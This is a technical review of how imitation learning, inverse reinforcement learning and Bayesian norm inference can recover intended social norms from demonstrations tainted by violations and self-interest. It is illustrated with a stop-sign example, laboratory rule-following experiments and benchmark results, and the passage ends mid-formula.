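# Learning norms from demonstrations contaminated by violations and self-interest

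## Demonstrations, norms and the ways demonstrators depart from them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behavior from recordings of someone else performing it, rather than from written rules or trial and error. Each recording, or demonstration, is a sequence of situations and the action that the demonstrator (a person or agent) took in each. The approach suits behavior that is easier to show than to specify. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

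Social norms are often hard to specify in the same way. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a care home where a new employee has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel, though nobody has written any of this down. A robot there would have to learn these norms largely by watching people. But people sometimes break a norm, and some of what looks like obedience is just people doing what suited them anyway. Demonstrations with either flaw are contaminated. The intended norm is the rule that the learner should acquire, whether or not every demonstrator follows it. How much of it can a machine still recover from contaminated demonstrations?

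### Copying what people do

An imitation learner produces a policy, which is a rule (usually a neural network) that maps situations to actions or probabilities of actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish methods that reproduce how demonstrators act from methods that try to infer why they act that way.

Behavior cloning is the simplest method and belongs to the "how" group. It treats every recorded pair of situation s and action a as a training example and adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In the notation of Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, it maximizes the product of π(a|s) over all the pairs, regardless of whether each action was good.

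One well-known weakness is that a small error can carry the policy into situations that no demonstrator visited, where it errs again. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe this as a cascade in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A different weakness matters more for contaminated data. According to Brown and colleagues, a clone usually performs about as well as its demonstrator does on average, and at best slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are spread roughly at random. Their tests on Atari video games support this. The demonstrations averaged 85.5 points on Enduro and the clone 83.4, while on Seaquest the demonstrations averaged 524 and the clone 530. The match was looser elsewhere, as on Beam Rider, where the demonstrations averaged 1,524 and the clone 1,269.

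Take an invented case, which will recur. The law requires every driver to come to a full stop at a stop sign. A camera records 100 approaches:

| Junction | Approaches | Stopped | Rolled through | Stopping rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross traffic | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Empty | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The overall rate of 60% is weak evidence that people usually follow the norm, because a driver with no regard for the law would also stop when a truck is crossing. Stopping goes against a driver's self-interest only at the empty junction, where it loses them a few seconds, and the rate there is 20%.

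A policy cloned from these drivers stops at an empty junction with some probability p. Cloning chooses the p that maximizes the probability of the recorded actions there, p¹⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰, which gives p = 10/50, or 20%. More recordings of the same drivers would make this estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the 100% that the law requires. Having the policy always take its most probable action doesn't help, because it then never stops at an empty junction. A policy that can't perceive cross traffic stops 60% of the time everywhere, which is worse than anything the drivers did, because it sometimes rolls into occupied junctions.

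### Asking why they do it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximize a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, and looks for the function that best explains the demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with a policy cloned from demonstrations, which only learns to turn right at a particular intersection. It also warns that the problem is ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy, so demonstrations alone do not identify a single one.

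People do not always pick the best option, so the inference needs some model of imperfect choice. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational: the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. A learner can then apply Bayes' rule: start with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiply by the probability that this function gives to the observed choices, and rescale.

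At the empty junction, four drivers roll for every one who stops, so the formula gives exp(β · (r_roll − r_stop)) = 4, which makes rolling worth about 1.39/β more than stopping. The learner concludes that rolling is better. No value of β reverses this, because under the model the more valuable option always gets at least half of the choices. Random slips could explain why a driver who prefers to stop rolls 10% or even 40% of the time, but not 80%.

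The inferred reward accurately describes the drivers' motives in total, including respect for the law and impatience, and at an empty junction impatience was stronger. It doesn't show who did what, because ten drivers who always stop and forty who never do would leave the same counts as fifty drivers who each stop one time in five. The intended norm is only one part of that total, so inferring why drivers act, rather than just how, does not by itself repair contaminated data. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about clumsy demonstrators, noting that ordinary IRL may find a superficial reward that overfits to their suboptimal behavior.

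The choice of rationality coefficient, β, can also introduce error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly damaging, which makes sense because a learner that expects near-perfect choices has to read every slip as a preference. Systematic errors are even harder to handle. When Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, treated systematically irrational people as merely noisy, the inferred reward was sometimes worse than the learner's starting guess. Yet with a correct model of the bias, an irrational demonstrator could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. The damage therefore comes mostly from misunderstanding why people depart from the ideal, and departures from norms have several possible explanations.

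### The norm, and five things that look alike

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, define a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of situations and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Norms can be prohibitions, which forbid an effect at all times, or obligations, which a condition triggers and the agent must fulfill within a set time. Under the stop-sign rule, for example, reaching the sign triggers an obligation, which the driver fulfills by stopping before entering the junction. This definition does not depend on whether the driver gains or loses by stopping, or on whether the car is able to roll through. Li and colleagues make the same separation in their test environment, where an action that breaks the norm remains physically possible.

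Oldenburg and Tan also give their learners a tolerance for violations, so that they expect others to comply with a norm at some minimum frequency below 100%. The basic algorithm of *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) has no such tolerance, so a single violation permanently removes an obligation from the list of candidates. An extended version instead counts cases and accepts an obligation once the ratio of compliant to violating cases passes a threshold. For the stop sign, that ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5, over all approaches but only 0.25 at empty junctions, so whether the algorithm accepts the obligation depends on which cases it counts together. Even a high count doesn't show that people approve of the behavior, so *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) stores how often people do something separately from how permissible it is.

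A mistake is a violation that the demonstrator did not intend, as when a driver misses a stop sign hidden behind a branch. A learner can average out such mistakes if they are rare and random, but some norms are hard to keep. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, a farmer was obliged to pay a cleaner in apples and had to run after the cleaner to do it. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this obligation was only 0.4, because it often treated the failed attempts as evidence that no such norm existed.

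The 40 rolling drivers commit violations for gain, knowingly breaking the rule to save a few seconds. Because such violations follow the incentive, they are most common where keeping the norm means giving up the most, which is also where compliance would have been most informative. Averaging the demonstrations makes this problem worse.

A justified exception can look the same on camera as a violation. For example, a car may pass a stop sign without stopping because a police officer is waving it through. The learner should copy the driver in that circumstance, because the fully stated norm allows it. As Oldenburg and Tan remark, people not only learn norms but also decide when it makes sense to follow them. Deleting every recording of a car that failed to stop would delete the exceptions along with the violations, and if a recording leaves out the officer's gesture, no algorithm can tell afterward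 whether it shows an exception or a violation.

Compliance that self-interest would have produced anyway is the hardest of the five to notice, since nobody has done anything wrong. The 50 stops in front of cross traffic, for example, are compatible with a strong norm of stopping and with no norm at all. Oldenburg and Tan found similar cases for prohibitions, which they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Their learner came to believe that moving was banned while the river was more than 55% dirty, when in fact the river hardly ever got that dirty because others kept cleaning it. People seem to guard against this error by distinguishing desires from norms. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) compared laypeople's judgments with a Bayesian model and simplified versions of it. Versions that left out either desires or norms could not make accurate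 inferences. Whatever the algorithm, the data limit how well desires and norms can be told apart.

Demonstrators may also stage their behavior for the learner. A driver who knows that the recording will train a car may stop at every sign that day, even at empty junctions. This looks like the best possible evidence, because the driver is complying against self-interest, but it reveals little about how the driver behaves on other days. Staged behavior may help the learner find the intended norm if the driver is acting out obedience to that norm, but it may not if the driver has something to gain from what the machine learns.

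### Measuring norm recovery

Scoring an imitation learner by how well it predicts held-out demonstrations can favor a policy that copies violations over one that follows the norm. On the 100 approaches, a policy that stops for cross traffic but rolls through empty junctions matches 90 of the drivers' actions, while a policy that always stops, as the law requires, matches 60. The gap is even larger when the policies are scored by likelihood, because the lawful policy gives probability zero to 40 of the observed actions. Testing on new recordings of the same drivers would not fix this, since they would favor the same policy.

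A proper score therefore compares the learner with the norm, which requires knowing the norm. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows the exact limits that real drivers respect. They instead add a constraint to a simulated environment, train artificial demonstrators to obey it, and test whether a learner can recover it. This makes exact scoring possible, but it means that the demonstrators' violations are artificial too.

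When the learner chooses among explicit candidate rules, the natural measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the rules it adopts that are real, and recall is the share of the real rules that it adopts. Oldenburg and Tan's learner had 68 candidates, of which five were in force, and it adopted a rule once its belief in that rule reached 0.95. A quarter of the way through an episode, its precision was 0.47 and its recall 0.25. By the end, recall had risen to 0.83 but precision had fallen to 0.32, or roughly two spurious rules for every real one. Both measures are needed because a learner that adopts every candidate has perfect recall, yet a robot following all those rules could hardly move.

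Many methods never state a rule, so researchers look at what the learned policy does. The violation rate is the share of the policy's runs that break the norm. *ILCL* (2025) uses a strict version, in which one violation at any moment marks the whole episode as a violation. Under this measure, a car that stops at 90% of empty junctions would complete a trip past ten of them without a violation only about 35% of the time. The clone from the example, which stops at 20%, would do so about once in ten million trips.

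A parked car commits no violations, so the benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues also measures the total reward that an agent collects before its first violation. Li and colleagues combine task completion and compliance in a single measure, "joint success", which counts an episode only if the agent finishes its task with no violations. They also designed the test episodes so that the shortest path always breaks the norm. This matters because a test with only busy junctions would give the stop-sign clone a perfect score. In Li and colleagues' environment, a planner with no information about the norms completed every task but had a joint success of 0%.

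The same benchmark distinguishes failing to learn a norm from failing to obey it. In each episode, a newcomer watches a simulated community and sees a public penalty whenever somebody breaks the hidden rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% joint success after watching and taking part, and 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. Most of the shortfall therefore came from failing to work out what the rule was.

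The last measure is transfer, which is whether a model can still apply the norm when the situation changes. The best model that Li and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had a joint success of 55.3% on familiar floor plans and 51.3% on new ones. A conventional reinforcement learner with a million steps of practice on each norm transferred much less well. On rules about where agents may go, it fell from 44.4% to 8.3%, which suggests that it had mostly learned the floor plan. To check for plain mimicry, Li and colleagues also took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the background agents an extra habit unrelated to the rule. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm.

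Transfer can also expose a difference between learners that behaved identically in the original setting, if complying with the norm now means giving up more reward. In a small example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a short route through a certain spot earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the demonstrators always take the detour. One learner infers a constraint that bans passing through the spot, while another infers a penalty for doing so, say 1.5. Both take the detour, since 9 beats 8.5. If the detour's reward then drops to 8, the learner with the constraint still takes it, but the learner with the penalty takes the short route, because 8.5 beats 8.

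## When behavior can distinguish a norm from self-interest

To separate a driver's respect for the law from self-interest, it helps to write the value of an action a as a sum of two parts:

V(a) = S(a) − w · v(a)

Here S(a) is self-interest, or what the driver would gain or lose from the action if the norm did not exist. v(a) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the norm weight w is how much the driver minds a violation, in the same units as S(a). Oldenburg and Tan build their simulated agents this way, except that each agent also multiplies its aversion to a violation by its degree of belief that the norm is in force. The single weight w combines these two factors, which makes it ambiguous, because a driver who is certain of the rule behaves exactly like one who is half sure of it and minds breaking it twice as much.

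Let c be the cost of stopping, or how much better off rolling through would leave a driver who had no norm. With choice sharpness b (the rationality coefficient β from before), the Boltzmann-rational model gives

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(c − w))).

In an example with b = 1, a crossing truck makes rolling 10 units worse than stopping, so c = −10. A driver with no norm stops with probability 0.99995, and a driver with w = 3 stops with probability 0.999998. Together, all 50 stops at the busy junction favor the norm by a factor of only 1.002. At an empty junction where stopping is 1.386 units worse than rolling, the driver with no norm stops 20% of the time and the driver with w = 3 stops 83% of the time. A single stop there favors the norm by a factor of about 4.

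If drivers never made random choices, their behavior at the busy junction would reveal nothing about w. They would stop whenever w exceeded c, so a stop where c is negative fits every w from zero upward. Learning about the norm therefore requires some conflict between norm and interest, but very strong conflict is nearly as uninformative as none. For example, almost everyone breaks the speed limit on the way to the emergency room, whatever they think of speed limits. In the formula, one observation carries b² · P(1 − P) units of statistical information about w, which peaks when the driver is as likely to stop as to roll. By this measure, one approach to the empty junction by a driver with no norm gives about as much information as 3,500 approaches to the busy one.

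### One stopping rate, many explanations

The comparison above took it as given that stopping costs 1.386, but no camera records that number. The recorded stopping rate of 20% fixes only b(c − w), at 1.386. Even if b is known to be 1, every pair of c and w that differ by 1.386 fits equally well:

| Explanation | c | w | Stops now | Stops if the norm vanished | Stops if stopping cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
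| No norm | 1.386 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Moderate norm | 3 | 1.61 | 20% | 4.7% | 83% |
| Strong norm | 6 | 4.61 | 20% | 0.2% | 99% |

More recordings at the same junction would not break the tie between the three rows. The tie doesn't matter for predicting what these drivers will do at this junction. It does matter to anyone who wants a machine to keep the drivers' respect for the law and discard their impatience, because in the first row the drivers have no respect for the law.

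The subtraction is an assumption about how norms work. Hoeft and colleagues (2025) suggest that when little is at stake, legal norms simplify a decision rather than add one more consideration to it. They draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people without a legal norm may well decide as economists imagine, by weighing all their reasons. On this view, a driver who accepts the stop rule doesn't weigh the lost seconds, and would stop as reliably for a six-second delay as for a three-second one. A fixed w can't reproduce that exactly, though a very large w comes close. The formula could therefore be wrong, and varying how long stopping takes would test it.

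### What the theorems prove, and from what premises

The stop-sign tie is a small instance of a problem as old as IRL. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed an optimal demonstrator in a known environment, characterized all the reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal, and called the size of that set a key issue. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme case of a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every behavior optimal. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This determines which reward the algorithm returns but adds no evidence about which reward the demonstrator has.

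Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, replaced the perfect optimizer with one who also values some randomness in choice, which makes the demonstrator Boltzmann-rational over long-run values. They then granted the learner everything except the reward: the exact policy π(a|s), the probability T(s′|s, a) of each next situation s′, the discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards, and the degree of randomness λ. Their first theorem says that for any function v, which assigns a long-run value to each situation, exactly one reward function fits:

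f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

This is because there are nk rewards to find with n situations and k actions, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so each situation leaves one number undetermined, or n in total.

The same behavior can reflect what a demonstrator values now or what the demonstrator expects later, which makes norms hard to distinguish from sanctions. For example, the moderate norm in the table has w = 1.61. A driver with this weight may dislike rolling through. Another driver may not mind it, but face a 10% chance of a fine that would hurt ten times as much, 16.1 units (ignoring the discount). Both drivers stop 20% of the time.

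Demonstrations from a second environment can distinguish between rewards that explain the first equally well. In their next theorem, Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators who share a reward function but face different discount factors or transition probabilities. If the two settings differ enough, under a condition the theorem specifies, either the reward is unique up to an added constant or no single reward fits both demonstrators. For the stop sign, the second setting could be the same junction with its camera removed. If drivers stop just as often there, they were not stopping to avoid the fine. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

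In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check, based on the rank of a matrix (the number of independent equations it contains) built from the two sets of transition probabilities. In a 100-cell grid, two demonstrators whose moves went astray at rates of 0.4 and 0.2 were enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

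The same work contains a negative result that applies to roads. If part of the situation changes independently of the demonstrator and everything else, as weather does, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the full reward. Rolland and colleagues found two ways to deal with this limit. In a grid with random wind, four demonstrators under different winds did not reveal the reward, but a reward that fitted all four still trained an optimal policy for a new wind. In a model of a firm's investments, the reward was again not identifiable until the researchers supplied the three quantities it combines (sales, existing capital and new investment). They could then recover the reward exactly, because only the three weights were left to find.

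The second route is more useful for norms. Splitting a driver's value into seconds lost and violations committed also reduces a table of rewards to a few weights. But someone has to choose the right quantities beforehand, and if violations are left out, the learner will never find a norm.

Some remaining ambiguities are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare sources of data with the tasks the learned reward will be used for. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decision in the task, the learner needs no more data. By that standard, one stopping rate is enough to imitate the drivers on the same road, but building a lawful driver requires more data.

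### When nobody knows how people choose

All of these positive results assume a known link between what people want and what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior, biases included. The learner observes the behavior perfectly and must infer both the reward function and the planner.

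Behavior alone can't distinguish a norm from self-interest, because for any behavior and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behavior. The usual rolling at the empty junction could come from a driver who wants to roll and chooses well, one who wants to stop and reliably does the opposite, or one who wants nothing and rolls by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the proof is trivial. Their more surprising claim is that a preference for simple explanations does not help. The shortest computer program that describes the pair "wants to roll, chooses well" is about as long as the shortest one for "wants to stop, chooses badly", and absurd pairs such as the reflex driver have close to the shortest programs of all. Observing behavior in more environments need not help either, since a planner could choose badly in all of them.

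The second half of their case, that the explanations people find reasonable are complicated, is weaker than the first. They present it as a conjecture and argue for it from the variety of human biases and from disagreement between cultures. They also note that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, which they take to show that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, such as that someone who keeps failing to reach a goal may still want it. A learner needs such assumptions too, and the practical question is how wrong they can be without misleading it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far a demonstrator may stray from each standard model of choice before the inferred reward goes wrong.

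Several of the premises look doubtful for people who break norms. The theorems about two demonstrators assume that both have the same reward, but a law-abiding driver and a scofflaw differ in the very weight the learner is trying to infer. If only the law-abiding driver passed cameras, the learner would attribute the difference in their behavior to the cameras. Mixture models address the separate problem of telling such types apart without labels. The theorems also assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes, but respect for a rule may depend on whether other people follow it. They also assume that the learner knows the environment as the demonstrator sees it. Drivers respond to the chance of a fine as they perceive it, which may be very different from the real chance.

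### Conscience, punishment and reputation

Even a correct estimate of w lumps several motives together. It is useful to split it once more:

w = m + qF + r

The term m is the internalized norm, which operates even when nobody is looking. The term qF is the expected punishment, the chance of a penalty times its size. The term r is concern for reputation, which matters only if someone can connect the act to the person. A recording of a driver on a public road with police nearby shows the effect of their sum.

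Economists have designed laboratory experiments that remove these terms. In a task devised by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, participants walk a stick figure past five traffic lights. The stated rule is to wait at each red light until it turns green, but waiting costs money and nothing happens to anyone who walks on. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports a rule-following rate of 62.5%.

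Gächter and colleagues simplified the task to a single light and ran it and its variants with about 14,000 people, mostly American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant started with 20 money units, worth one dollar in total, and lost one unit per second until their circle crossed the finish line. The light turned green after 12 seconds. Participants were anonymous and alone, and breaking the rule hurt nobody and carried no penalty. This means qF was zero and r was close to zero. Still, 65.6% waited for the green light, giving up about 48% of what they could have earned. In a version with no traffic light, only a gray area and a cross that eventually disappeared, 59.7% waited, so road habits can't explain much of the result.

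The researchers asked some participants beforehand what they would earn by following the rule and by breaking it. Of these participants, 57.8% waited, compared with 70.0% of those who went straight to the task. Both groups faced the same payoffs, so attention to the payoffs seems to have caused the difference. This is a problem for any learner that infers a fixed reward from behavior.

Reputation had little visible effect. When 103 students did the task in a university laboratory, where the experimenters knew who they were, 60.2% waited, compared with 57.8% of anonymous online participants who had answered the same questions. But the two populations differed, and the student sample was too small to rule out an effect of around ten percentage points. All the participants also knew that researchers would see the data, so nobody was entirely unobserved.

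Other people's expectations still influence people who act anonymously. In a separate experiment, participants said whether they would wait at the light under each of five assumptions about how many others followed the rule. On average, 28.5% said they would wait if hardly anyone else did, and 56% if nearly everyone did. One in five would wait in every case, and about a third would never wait. Observed behavior had a similar effect. When participants repeated the task on their own, 77.2% waited, compared with only 55% of those who saw six others jump the light. The weight people gave the rule therefore depended on the behavior around them, which violates the assumption that the reward stays fixed across environments.

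The last experiment added the other motives one at a time, with different participants in each condition:

| Condition | Does breaking the rule pay? | Share who waited |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | Yes | 55% |
| Breaking it also cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | Yes | 61% |
| Same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | Yes | 62% |
| Same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | No | 78% |

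Between the last two rows, self-interest switches from favoring breaking the rule to favoring following it, yet the share who waited rises by only 16 percentage points. Most people in this population would therefore have complied even without heavy punishment. An observer who saw only the last row could not know this, because a person who cared only about money would also have followed the rule.

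The last row also shows that a measure of motive can mean different things under different conditions. Gächter and colleagues use the share of people who follow the rule whatever others do or think to estimate how many have intrinsic respect for it. That share was about 27% in the first condition and 57% under the 90% penalty, but people who always comply under the penalty may just be afraid of losing the money.

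It is unclear how well the percentages transfer to traffic. Less than a dollar was at stake, the rule was deliberately pointless, and an authority had explicitly stated it, whereas many norms have no author. The method of keeping the rule fixed and removing one motive at a time transfers better.

### Does a learner need the motive?

Once a learner has a rule, people's reasons for following it no longer matter. A car has to stop at stop signs whether human drivers stop out of conscience or fear. If it treats "always stop" as a fixed limit on its actions, it will stop whether or not there is a camera.

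A system that learns the rule from people under enforcement may not follow it once the enforcement is gone. For example, a system could learn only from Gächter and colleagues' 90% condition and then act where there is no penalty. A clone that never registered the penalty would wait 78% of the time. An IRL system that explains all the waiting by the penalty would have learned to protect its earnings, so it would jump the light. People with the donation at stake but no penalty waited 61% of the time. None of these matches the intended norm, which is to wait every time, and the IRL system is furthest from it even though it may fit its training data well.

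A deeper problem is that a penalty and a price can affect behavior in the same way. Drivers avoid a toll road, and they avoid running a stop sign with a camera on it. A machine that learns from them should take the road if the toll is lifted, but keep stopping at the sign if the camera breaks. If it has seen only that drivers avoid both charges, it has no basis for treating the two cases differently. To find out that there is a rule, it needs some information about people's motives or what they approve of. Cao and colleagues give a related reason from economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy does, so patterns recorded under the old policy can't be relied on under the new one. A self-driving car also has to predict which human drivers will still stop once the camera is gone.

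### Data that can tell them apart

The most direct remedy is to vary what compliance costs. Suppose that the cost of stopping is proportional to the delay, c = k · t, with t in seconds. The log-odds of rolling are then

b(c − w) = bk · t − bw,

which is a straight line in t. Stopping rates at several delays give its slope bk and its intercept −bw, and dividing one by the other gives w/k, the norm's weight in seconds of waiting. Neither b nor k has to be known separately. If the 20% came from junctions with a three-second delay, doubling the delay would cut the rate to 5.9% under the "no norm" explanation and to 1.2% under the "moderate norm", whose weight comes out at 1.6 seconds.

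Not every kind of variation helps separate c from w. Charging every driver the same extra dollar to stop would show only how sharply they respond to money. The straight line separates the two because it can be extended to a delay of zero, where self-interest is assumed to have no effect. If drivers also dislike braking, self-interest still matters at zero delay, and the learner will underestimate the norm. If the line is flat, drivers may not be weighing the delay at all, as Raz's account would predict.

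Removing observers and penalties isolates m, the part of the weight that depends on neither. The demonstrators have to believe both are gone, which is hard to arrange on a public road and raises questions of consent. Experiments on generosity face a similar difficulty. In a dictator game, one person divides money with a recipient who has no say, and Gächter and colleagues cite an average sacrifice of 28% of the possible gains. People may give some of that because they don't want to look selfish, even to themselves. An experimenter can test this by offering an excuse, such as the option of not finding out what the recipient will get. Giving that continues despite the excuse is better evidence of a norm of fairness than giving that stops.

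A learner can also measure self-interest separately, where the norm does not apply. If the same drivers stop 4.7% of the time at an otherwise identical junction without a sign, then b · c is 3, and the 20% at the signed junction implies b · w = 1.61. If they stop 20% of the time without the sign too, the sign adds nothing. Many methods for learning constraints assume the reward is already known. An otherwise identical junction is hard to find, because towns tend to put stop signs where stopping is worth more. Drivers may also carry the habit of stopping over to junctions without a sign. The learner would then count part of the norm's effect as self-interest and underestimate w.

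## Inferring norms from actions that cost the actor

When a driver stops at an empty junction, they give up a few seconds for no visible benefit, and a rule would explain why. Bayesian norm inference turns this reasoning into a calculation. The learner starts with a list of candidate norms and a prior probability for each. It also needs a model that predicts how a self-interested planner would act with the norm in force and without it. After each observed action, it updates the odds of the norm, which are the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't:

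new odds = old odds × P(action | norm) / P(action | no norm)

In the earlier example, a driver with no norm stops at the empty junction 20% of the time, and a driver with a norm weight of 3 stops 83% of the time. Each stop therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 4.2, and each failure to stop multiplies them by 0.21. If the prior probability of the norm is 5%, three stops in a row raise it to 79%. If the fourth driver rolls through, the probability drops to 44%, and if the fifth stops, it recovers to 77%. A violation lowers the probability without ruling out the norm, because under the model even a driver who respects the sign rolls through 17% of the time.

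The full record from the empty junction has 10 stops and 40 rolls, which cut the odds that a norm exists by a factor of about 10²¹. The learner becomes practically certain that there is no norm, although the law is in force. The arithmetic is correct, and the error comes from the model's assumption that nearly everyone under a norm would follow it.

### From avoided places to odds

Oren and Meneguzzi's *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* describes a non-probabilistic method that assumes everyone draws on the same known library of plans. A program infers a traveler's goal from their movements, generates the other plans that would reach it, and compares them with the plan the traveler chose. It lists places the traveler visited as possible obligations and places that only the alternatives pass through as possible prohibitions. If a society bans transit through London, for example,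 people going from Aberdeen to Paris would take other routes, and the program would list London as a possible prohibition.

The program does not account for the cost of the alternatives, so it could mistake a road that drivers avoid because of potholes for a forbidden one. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost lead to false norms being inferred, and that a rational agent may break a real norm when the gain outweighs the penalty. Their evidence is an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, in which an implementation found the norms if every driver obeyed them. They gave no test results for the extended version, which allows for violations by counting cases.

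In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) combine plan recognition with Bayes' rule to learn from both compliance and violations. They compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. In their model, a traveler has some probability, called the compliance rate, of discarding every plan that breaks the norm and picking at random from the rest. Otherwise, the traveler picks at random from all the plans.

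The compliance rate that the learner assumes can determine whether the evidence favors a norm. In the earlier comparison, drivers stop 4.7% of the time at a junction without a sign and 20% of the time at the signed one. If the learner assumes that 16% of drivers obey the sign and the rest ignore it, the 50 approaches favor the norm by about 1,650 to 1. If it assumes that 90% obey, the same approaches count against the norm by more than 10²⁷ to 1. The evidence switches from favoring the norm to counting against it at an assumed rate of about 43%.

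Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on a network of 35 places with 1,932 candidate norms, seven of them in force. They scored the learner on its behavior rather than on its list of norms. Precision was the share of its own trips that broke no real norm, and recall was the share of lawful trips that it still considered open to it. After 20 observed trips, the averages were:

| Chance that a traveler ignored the norms | Precision | Recall |
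|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 67% | 85% |
| 60% | 62% | 81% |
| 100% | 57% | 74% |

The older plan-recognition method scored zero on both measures from the fifth trip onward, at every level of violation. It inferred so many norms that it ruled out the lawful trips too.

The last row of the table looks too good, because routes chosen by travelers who all ignore the norms contain no information about those norms. The learner must have relied on the visible penalties that followed about 98% of violations in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how much it could have learned from behavior alone. Travelers who ignored the norms also chose a route at random rather than selfishly choosing the lowest-cost one, which spreads violations evenly instead of concentrating them where they benefit the traveler. Cranefield and colleagues left the cost of plans to future work and expected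 that including it would make norms easier to identify.

A learner that works from a fixed list of norms can't find one that isn't on it. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the list with a grammar that can generate norms of any length. Their program starts with a random norm and repeatedly swaps part of it for a newly generated piece. It keeps each change with a probability that depends on the prior and on how well the new norm explains the observations. This random walk is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), and given enough steps, it visits each norm in proportion to its probability.

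They tested it on a simulated robot arm that moved five blocks among three zones. After a red block went into zone 1, the next block had to go into zone 2, except that square blocks could also go into zone 3. The share of runs in which the robot ignored this norm ranged from 0 to 55%. When that share was about a quarter or less, the program rated the true norm, or an equivalent one, as the most probable. At higher shares, it sometimes rated "no norm" as more probable. Even at 55%, a learner that adopted the norm its random walk visited most often would have complied in 82% of its own runs. But the norm only applies after a red block has gone into zone 1, so a robot could often comply by chance.

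These results also depended on giving the learner the rate at which the robot ignored the norm, which nobody knows for real drivers. The random walks had not converged either, since a statistic that should fall toward 1 as they lengthen rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The frequency of visits was therefore not yet a reliable estimate of probability.

### How people make the inference

Unlike these experiments, Tan and Ong's *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* models what the actor wants. It treats desires as personal and norms as common to everyone in the same setting, so one person's behavior is evidence about the norm for all of them. To see whether people reason this way, Tan and Ong gave 200 Americans two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and in the other, a pedestrian drops some paper. A bystander then either objects or says nothing.

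Tan and Ong compared the participants' judgments with three versions of their model. The version in which norms influenced actions both directly and by shaping desires had an average correlation of 0.939 with those judgments over the two stories. The average was 0.931 for the version in which norms and desires acted independently, and 0.905 for the version in which norms worked only through desires.

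Most of the evidence that the model needs norms comes from the littering story, where a version with only desires reached 0.772 and the first model reached 0.934. In the tray story, both reached 0.944.

Participants lowered their belief in a norm after a violation and raised it again if the bystander objected. But many were already sure of the norm before anyone acted, so compliance could raise their belief only slightly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to violations than of how they respond to costly compliance.

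Current language models have difficulty with this kind of inference. In Li and colleagues' simulated communities, the models learned from penalties for their own violations but made little use of what other agents did.

### Five norms among 68 candidates

Oldenburg and Tan built the idea of shared norms into agents that plan ahead. Each agent maximizes a norm-augmented reward:

R′ = R − Σ P(N | h) Σ C(v) · v(h)

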